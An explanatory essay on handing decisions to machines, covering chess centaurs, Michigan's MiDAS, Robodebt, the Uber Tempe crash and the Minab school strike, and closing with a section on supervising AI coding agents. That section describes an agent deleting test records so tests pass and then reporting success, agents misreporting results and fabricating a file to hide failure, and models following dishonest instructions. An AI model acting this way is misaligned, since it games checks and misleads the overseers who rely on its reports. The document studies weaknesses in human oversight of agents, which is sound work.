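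Kasparov could have drawn the game by moving his queen deep into Deep Blue's side of the board (to the square e3) and letting the machine capture a bishop. His queen could then have attacked the enemy king repeatedly without giving it a safe place to hide, which is a draw by perpetual check. The more obvious reply, exchanging queens, loses slowly. The draw was hard to find. Hartston (1997) explained in *Chess*, a newspaper column, that one of Deep Blue's defences fails only because of a small pawn move whose purpose becomes clear many moves later.

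Deep Blue had also missed the draw, which lay slightly beyond the depth to which it searched. In its log, reprinted in *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), the main line continues with the exchange of queens and leaves Deep Blue ahead by the equivalent of about 1.6 pawns.

A common explanation is that Kasparov trusted the machine's calculation and didn't look for a forced draw because he assumed such a strong computer would never allow one. Nobody can verify what he was thinking, and he had been losing all afternoon and may simply have wanted to stop. But the explanation fits what he said after the third game. He called the draw "easy" and could not understand how a machine that had found a brilliant bishop move earlier in the game had overlooked it.

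A person who could find that bishop move would probably have found the draw as well. But Deep Blue's success on each problem depended on how far ahead it had to search. It could search far enough to find the reasons for the bishop move, on which it spent about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, but the drawing line was a little too long. Someone who sees a machine solve one hard problem therefore can't assume that it has solved the next one.

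It is still not certain that the position was a draw. Hartston reports that Deep Blue's programmers later gave the queen move to the machine, which calculated a draw after several minutes. In 2014 a chess engine (a program that analyses positions and chooses moves) cut its estimate of White's advantage from about two pawns to 0.4 of a pawn in four seconds. Silver concluded that the queen move would have saved the game. A reader objected that a deeper search finds no perpetual check, only an endgame in which Black is a pawn down. Members of a computer-chess forum disagreed about it again in 2017, in the thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, and one of them reported that Kasparov called the position lost in his later book.

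Resigning was a mistake whichever side is right. It guaranteed a loss, whereas Kasparov would have had a good chance of a draw with the queen move, because Deep Blue's own analysis found no win against it. He lost the match by one point, so a draw in this game would have tied the match if the other games had gone the same way.

According to a popular story, a bug caused all this by making Deep Blue play a pointless rook move near the end of the first game, which Kasparov took as a sign that the machine could see extraordinarily far ahead. Silver (2015) mentions in *Deep Blue's cheating move* that Time magazine was still discussing the bug in 2015. The bug may well have been real, but reports from the match give little support to the rest of the story. The rook move was Deep Blue's last before it lost, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Schaeffer and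 Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant afterwards and write that the machine's play "exactly matched his expectations".

In the second game, Deep Blue shocked Kasparov by passing up the chance to win pawns and shutting down his counterattack instead. He suggested that a human might be choosing the moves, and later credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger". The moves were sound, and if anything about Deep Blue misled Kasparov, it was probably its good moves. Three leading engines of 2015 also chose to leave the pawns alone, although one of them found that the more direct route could have worked too.

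Vladimir Kramnik, who also held a world title, made a similar mistake against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. In the sixth of eight games he gave up a piece for an attack, which is risky against a computer, and the program defended accurately. Kramnik resigned, but later analysis suggested that Deep Fritz probably could not have forced a win. The match ended 4–4, so a draw in that game would have won him the match. He had practised against a copy of the program for months, so familiarity with a machine doesn't always prevent this kind of error.

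Two resignations can't show that players give up too soon against computers more often than against people. Kasparov said he had never resigned a drawn position before, but to establish a pattern someone would have to count how often grandmasters resign such positions against each other.

### Amateurs, grandmasters and engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people and computers should play on the same side. In the first such match, in León, Spain, in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov could each consult an engine and each had an hour per game. They tied 3–3.

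Later "freestyle" tournaments dropped most restrictions. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them online, called the PAL/CSS events. They were open to people, engines and any mixture of the two, including centaurs, which are players or teams that use an engine while a human chooses the moves. Two American amateurs, playing as ZackS, won the first event against a field that included grandmasters with engines.

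Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method can beat both a strong machine playing alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. Nobody measured how well each team worked, so admirers inferred from the victory that the winners' process was good. Later results don't settle the question. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaurs consistently took first place, but the listed winner of the second event was an entry running the chess computer Hydra. Vasik Rajlich, who won two of the eight events, had written Rybka, one of the best engines of the time. Knowing his engine may have helped him as much as any method that others could copy.

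In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle play with engines playing alone. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves in 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines in the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places, where equally good groups would have taken about 50 each. But when he ranked them by average error, meaning how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, freestyle entries took slightly less than an even share.

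Both results can be true because matching counts how often a player departs from the best move, while average error also depends on how much each departure loses. A team that matches the engine on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the others has an average error of 0.06 pawns. An opponent that matches on 60 moves but loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others has an average error of 0.04 pawns, and is probably the better player. Two moves are often almost equally good, so the size of errors is usually the better guide to strength.

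Regan's figures make it hard to believe that human guidance gave freestyle teams an overwhelming advantage, but they don't prove that people had stopped helping by 2008. The engines with the smallest errors came mostly from test matches that allowed more thinking time than freestyle players had. The freestyle events also admitted engines without human partners, which makes it harder to compare teams with engines alone.

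Kasparov's claim that strong players don't necessarily make strong centaurs has better support. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 people through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, in which people choose and adjust an engine but let it make the moves. In ordinary chess, players rated 183 points higher were about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the same difference in rating had almost no effect, but players whose record in centaur games was one standard deviation better were about 8 percentage points more likely to win.

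The researchers also found no relation between a player's ordinary rating and their skill in centaur chess. In engine tournaments the relation was negative, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, from 84 games). Both results come from a method that tests whether players became better centaurs as their own ratings rose. It does not directly compare strong players with weak ones. The stronger evidence is that ordinary ratings barely predicted who won centaur games.

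Krakowski and colleagues also traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating, with a modest average of 1,994. The researchers found no published explanation of exactly what people contribute in engine tournaments, perhaps because the winners keep their settings secret.

But a difference in skill between centaurs does not show that centaurs are better than engines. If every human partner made their engine slightly worse, those who interfered least would win most and appear more skilled. The same could happen in a benefits office, where the officer with the best record might be the one who overrides the machine least, even if the machine would do better alone.

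### When did people stop improving the engine's play?

Engines got much better in these years. Developers had been adding 30 to 40 Elo points a year, and after Rybka appeared gains of 80 to 100 were no longer unusual. Silver put the total gain from software alone, on equal hardware, at more than 700 points by 2014. On the Elo scale,

*expected score of the stronger side = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400)).*

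A chess player rated 700 points above an opponent can expect to score about 98% of the available points in their games. In Krakowski and colleagues' study, the players' ratings averaged slightly above 1,800 and those of the engines they used averaged 3,155. Ratings for people and engines are only roughly comparable, but taken at face value, that gap would give the engine 99.96%. A player that far behind could still help, but only by correctly noticing something the engine had missed.

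Strong players seem to have lost interest first. The average rating of people in centaur tournaments, where humans play with the help of engines, fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about centaur teams, found it hard to see that they still had much advantage over engines alone, and doubted that any advantage would last. But as late as 2017, Kasparov said he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines.

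In 2017, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team of human and engine came third. One tournament can't establish exactly when engines overtook such teams, because a few different results could have reversed the order. But by 2017 an engine alone could win the kind of event that amateurs with engines had won in 2005.

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines throughout. If human judgement still adds anything, it should be easiest to see here. In the federation's 32nd world championship final, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to a New York Times extract in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players*. The player who finished last lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, so only four of the 120 games among the other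 16 players had a winner.

The next final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that all ten wins were awarded after the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. The other 16 finalists drew all 120 games against each other, and the ten with a win against Dronov shared the title. The federation then could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final and started it with 15. Tani proposed postponing the 35th for the same reason. Interest in lower-level tournaments has held up better, and entries to one large class of them rose by about 6% from 2023 to 2024.

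### What the draws leave open

These draws can't show that people now add nothing, because every finalist had both an engine and a human. If all the humans helped their engines equally, their contributions would cancel out. Most experts also believe that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Once two players are good enough never to lose, any further skill won't change the result.

A small advantage could also go unnoticed by chance. If one game in 40 between these players had a winner on average, all 120 games would still end in draws about 5% of the time. The fall from four decisive games to none could be luck too. Still, the results put a low limit on how often human skill can decide a game between two well-equipped opponents.

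A direct test would enter an engine without a human partner, with the same hardware and the same time to think. Such tests are rarer than one might expect for a game so easy to study. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 recent lines of chess research and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less explored subjects. They also warn that showing people play better with AI does not establish synergy.

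Correspondence players say they still contribute. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final on a tiebreak, describes his methods in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). He argues that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place, and that a player who always accepts the engine's first choice will miss good ideas.

Edwards's best example is his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a knight, but a few moves later he could sacrifice the bishop and win. He reports that an engine would reject the idea for days but confirm the win once he gave it the later position. He knew this type of sacrifice unusually well because he had written a book about it.

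Edwards directed the engine to the moves he wanted analysed, and the analysis confirmed his idea before he had to commit to it. This is much safer than the usual override, in which an officer replaces the machine's answer with their own and may never learn which was right. It also takes time, which correspondence players have plenty of.

Edwards is explaining his own success, using examples he chose. The wins for which he gives himself most credit come from games that began between 2014 and 2017, and newer engines may not need such hints. In three of his draws from the final, he let the computer find the way to equality. He also blames a poor Russian result in a team championship mainly on sanctions that kept players from getting powerful computers. If he is right, human planning could not make up for the lack of computing power. But three of the ten people who shared the next world title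 were Russian.

### Simulated partners

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated teams of a human and a computer to test how much the weaker partner could add. For the human, they used Maia, a program trained to imitate human games and rated about 1,900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. The team played any move both programs suggested, and when they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

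In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team, with a manager trained on the partners' results | 54% |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 80% |

Before choosing, the oracle tried both suggested moves against an exact copy of the opponent, which no real player could do. Its score shows how much the team could gain from choosing better between them.

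The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its best setting it would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but as manager it raised the team's score only to about 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it chose moves that would have worked if it had played the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela had to play on from them. A senior specialist could make the same mistake by approving a treatment plan that the ward's junior staff can't carry out. The trained manager got better results, although it wasn't given the suggested moves and predicted only which partner was likely to do better in the position.

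The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Both realistic managers improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle improved the team every time, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia's moves could still help in a few positions, but the realistic managers couldn't tell which ones.

No people took part in these games, and Maia chose its moves without looking ahead. Real centaurs can also ask the engine to analyse an idea further, as Edwards did, instead of picking one of two finished suggestions. The two managers' failure therefore doesn't prove that a skilled person would fail, but it weakens the argument that a person must be worth keeping because they sometimes have knowledge the machine lacks.

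Shoresh and Loewenstein also suggest that a person who knew nothing about chess would probably fail as a centaur. Their trained manager had learned at least some chess, since it focused more on pieces under attack than on others. Krakowski and colleagues' results are compatible with this suggestion, because their sample contained only registered players. An overseer may not need to be the best in the field, but nothing in the chess evidence supports appointing one who doesn't understand the work.

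### What carries over to other decisions

Chess shows that a machine can beat the best human before human help becomes useless. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, were still winning tournaments against engines eight years later. A department therefore shouldn't remove its officers just because a model has beaten them in a test, since they may still improve on its decisions.

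The chess record also shows how easily the value of human help can change. The advantage that human-computer teams had in 2005 had become doubtful by 2013, and well-informed people disagreed about it for years. An office that tested its reviewers only once could go on paying for reviews that now made its decisions worse, especially if it kept buying better software.

The time available also matters. Edwards could spend days testing an idea that his engine had rejected, which players in a one-hour game cannot do. Human help may therefore remain useful for longer in slow decisions, such as a complicated benefits appeal, than in fast ones. This is a reasonable guess, as nobody has directly compared slow and fast games using the same players and engines.

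Chess does not show how long teams of people and computers will remain best in other fields. Chess engines improved quickly partly because they are so quick to test. Rajlich tested changes to Rybka in tens of thousands of games lasting three or four seconds each. At four seconds a game, one computer can finish 20,000 games in less than a day, and every game has an undisputed result. A fraud model gets much poorer feedback. If it wrongly stops a payment and the claimant doesn't appeal, the error may never appear in the records.

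The rules of chess also stay the same, so an engine's rating cannot become worthless in the way that last year's accuracy figures can when a new benefit or a new kind of fraud appears. Krakowski and colleagues point out that businesses have conflicting goals, and that past data become a poor guide when conditions keep changing.

A very strong program can have blind spots even in a game with fixed rules. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program specifically to beat a superhuman one at the board game Go. The new program succeeded, although people could easily beat it. Fraudsters also look for weaknesses, so a model's accuracy on ordinary claims may not predict how it will perform against them.

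Chess also can't show how much accuracy to give up in order to avoid a disaster. A terrible blunder and a slow defeat both lose the player one point, whereas a wrong drug dose can kill. Ordinary tournaments still ban engines, however strong, because players and spectators want a contest between people. Similarly, if claimants are owed a hearing from a person, better software doesn't remove that obligation.

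## What has happened when institutions handed over decisions?

When a government or company hands over decisions too soon, the harm usually falls on other people, and years may pass before anyone in charge accepts that something is wrong. Official investigators have examined three such cases in detail: an unemployment-fraud system in Michigan, a debt-recovery scheme in Australia and a fatal crash in Arizona. The official findings on a fourth case, the bombing of a school in Iran, have not been published.

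### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later described how the program flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, ran the reply through a "logic tree", issued a finding of fraud and began collecting money. Failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to the 2023 appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, published on FindLaw.

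Staff could do any of these steps except produce the questionnaire, but the process could also run entirely without them. The person most likely to stop it was the accused, who had 30 days to object before the finding became final. The four claimants in the appeal had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them, so they had little reason to expect a letter. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that people who phoned the collections unit to dispute a finding had to hang up and call another number.

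Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they count different cases:

| Cases counted | Fraud findings that did not stand |
|---|---|
| An early, partial review | 93% |
| Cases that claimants appealed | 92% |
| 40,195 unappealed cases that the computer decided alone | 85% |
| 22,589 unappealed cases that the computer started and an investigator then handled | 44% |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the second from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The other two come from the agency's full review, reported in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 85% figure, about 34,000 false findings, is the best guide to how the computer performed unaided. It isn't the error rate for all of the system's decisions,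 because the review left out claims that MiDAS did not flag as fraud.

The agency also said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. They might still have had to repay it, but a fraud finding added penalties. Investigators seem to have prevented some false accusations, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Almost half of the findings were still wrong when investigators were involved.

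One common error was that the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have been working in March. Averaged wages were involved in 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that the State of Michigan (2017) described that May.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. A lawyer who led the policy group testified to having earlier advised against the fraud logic trees, without effect. In September the US Department of Labor warned that automated systems are not allowed to make fraud findings. The director replied that staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

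About 40,000 people had faced false accusations by then, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state had taken wages and tax refunds from some of them. After the full review, it began refunding $20.8 million but spent years fighting claims for further damages. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

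### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar averaging error on a much larger scale. From July 2015, its Department of Human Services tried to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

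Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The calculation therefore adds A$13,000 of nonexistent earnings to the 13 fortnights of unemployment, and the department demands money back.

Before Robodebt, officers looked into such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old, and failing to respond counted against them, as it had in Michigan.

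Officials knew about the main legal problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services told its sister department that the plan might need a change in the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme was intended to use averaging, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found the proposal misleading.

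Newspapers and campaigners were attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, as the financial regulator APRA notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). During that time, tribunals rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep pursuing the others. It stopped relying on averaging alone shortly before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

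The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

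Tribunals, lawyers and recipients had all found the error but could not make the department stop, so better error detection would not have protected these people.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a fixed route, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

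| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would now be likely to see her |
| 2 | Last chance to stop in time by braking hard |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

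Uber's software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. When it determined that a crash was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to act. After that, it was designed to use emergency braking only if this could prevent the crash entirely. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system during self-driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

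The operator could take control at any moment, but the last chance to stop came almost a second before the software registered the emergency. An operator who relied on the car to recognise danger would therefore have been too late. The operator had to watch the road as closely as a driver does, with almost nothing to do. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and was streaming a television show throughout the final trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

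Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed a safeguard. Cameras pointed at the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. It had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had evidence that the problem was common enough to check for.

This error came to light at once because someone died and a camera recorded it. Uber stopped road tests the next day. When it resumed them nine months later, it put two people in each car, left the factory automatic braking switched on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

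### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air attack destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. At least one American missile hit the school, according to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). The conflict-monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The building shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had belonged to the base until the authorities fenced it off more than a decade ago.

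At the time of the AP's July account, the US government had not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump was saying "I don't think it was us." Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November.

Officials speaking anonymously have given reporters much more detail, but their accounts differ. One told the AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

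The accounts of the school strike conflict most over AI's role. The Pentagon's main targeting program, Palantir's Maven, condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, not AI. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), by the partisan newsletter writer Erfan, officials involved in the unreleased review also told Bloomberg that too much reliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts.

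Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven also reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

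Most of these statements could be true together. People may have left an old record uncorrected, a program may have used it to recommend a target, and an officer may then have approved the target. We can therefore infer little about how much judgement a human exercised from the fact that they made the final decision. If both Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are right, staff accepted the software's recommendation but ignored its warnings, so "over-reliance on AI" only partly describes what happened.

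The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, but its public explanation of the error has been long delayed. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI could plausibly help with this. A wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, and software that compared old and new satellite images might have drawn attention to it.

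### Why institutions hand decisions over early

Savings from a handover appear in the next budget, while the harm from errors appears later and often falls on someone else. Robodebt began as a budget measure. In both benefit systems, each false debt or fraud finding counted as money to recover, so at first more errors would have looked like better performance to a manager who watched only those totals.

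Michigan's director took over in April 2014 and left in January 2017, almost six years before the state agreed to the $20 million settlement. A department that saved $2 million a year by dropping human review and paid $20 million in compensation in the eighth year would lose $4 million overall, but a manager who left after three years could claim to have saved $6 million.

Competition adds pressure to move quickly. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more test vehicles. But its rival Cruise used two per car, according to Fortune (2019), so competition did not force Uber's decision.

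In war, a slow decision can cost lives on one's own side. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Rechecking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take about 42 people working around the clock for a day, a small number for the Pentagon. Planners also choose many targets long before a war starts, so they would have more than a day to check them. But the administration had cut the office that was updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there.

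Institutions may also expect someone else to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

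The Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator was watching television and could have prevented the death, so deserved some of the blame. But a company that expects the operator to take the blame has less reason to pay for a second operator.

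In Michigan there was often no operator to blame. The appeals court granted immunity to the two remaining supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's forms and appeal procedures were unlawful for these claimants.

### Asking for a result without naming the means

Delegation can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants earned more for higher reported die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a program what to report for each roll or set a dial for it somewhere between accuracy and profit.

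About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote the rules. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they used the dial. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can get a false report without specifying a lie. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale and only one end produced fully honest reports.

The sums were small and participants were acting for themselves, so the experiments can't show how ministers or managers behave. But a savings target works much like the dial, because a minister can ask a department to recover a certain amount without telling anyone to bill people for debts they don't owe.

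In related experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did. Replacing staff with software may therefore remove people who would have refused or at least complained. Michigan's agency turned off its automatic decisions after its own staff complained.

### Would people have done better?

These cases can't show how often handovers go wrong, because successful ones, such as a payroll program that has worked for 20 years, don't prompt public inquiries. The Tempe crash alone would also give a misleading impression of driverless cars, since Waymo's have a good safety record.

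Some of the faults did not depend on automation. In Minab, people working from the same outdated record could have chosen the same building without AI. In Australia, a clerk averaging annual incomes by hand would have produced the same false and unlawful debts. But a clerk works slowly and might have heard enough objections to stop after a few hundred, while software let the government repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times.

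Michigan's appeal figures allow a rough comparison with human decisions. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed on appeal. That figure covers all kinds of cases, and some of the decisions may date from before the change. The agency's overall error rate was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have good grounds and often bring new facts to the hearing. Still, the figure gives little reason to think that Michigan could have fixed its system just by putting staff back in charge.

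## Can people supervise AI agents that act on their own?

The systems in Michigan and Australia made the same kind of decision repeatedly, so an investigator could check whether a single fraud finding was right. An AI agent carries out a task through many different actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, and most of these depend on earlier ones. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from software development.

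### From the first request to automatic approval

Suppose a programmer at the benefits department asks an agent to find out why some letters go to claimants' old addresses. The agent needs permission for each command. It first asks to list the files in a folder, and the programmer reads the request, sees it is harmless and approves it. The next 30 are harmless too. By the fortieth, the programmer is clicking before the text has fully appeared. The program offers to stop asking permission for Python commands, and the programmer accepts, although an agent can do almost anything with one.

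An hour later, one test keeps failing because 200 of the test records have no postcode. The agent deletes those records and the test passes. All its later changes depend on every address having a postcode. When it finishes, the agent correctly reports that letters now go to current addresses and that all tests pass. The programmer checks one letter, finds it correct and starts the next task with automatic approval switched on. A month later, the department discovers that it has stopped writing to claimants with no fixed address.

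An officer with a fraud score has one output to judge, but this programmer had hundreds. Reading 500 requests for ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, perhaps longer than the agent needs for the whole task. Small error rates also add up. If each action has a chance *e* of being a serious mistake, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is

*1 − (1 − e)^n.*

If an agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions, a task of 500 actions has a 39% chance of containing at least one. Later steps may build on that mistake, as happened with the deleted records.

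People also need to check the agent's written account of its work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe research in which agents misreported what a program had returned, or hid a failure by fabricating a file. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

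### What users do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

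In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered at least 50 requests.

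Approval fatigue would produce a drop like this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

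Many users have turned off permission requests instead of reading them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without any approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

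### Complacency, trust or a different way of watching?

Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. The technology site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Part of the increase arises because people who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they seldom need to interrupt it.

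Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching a dangerous action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they must be reading at least some of them and probably haven't just become complacent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, likewise found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Concentrating on plans is sensible, because a plan is short and a bad one can waste hours. But the plan for fixing the department's letters would not have mentioned deleting any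 records.

People may not always judge plans better than AI agents do. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

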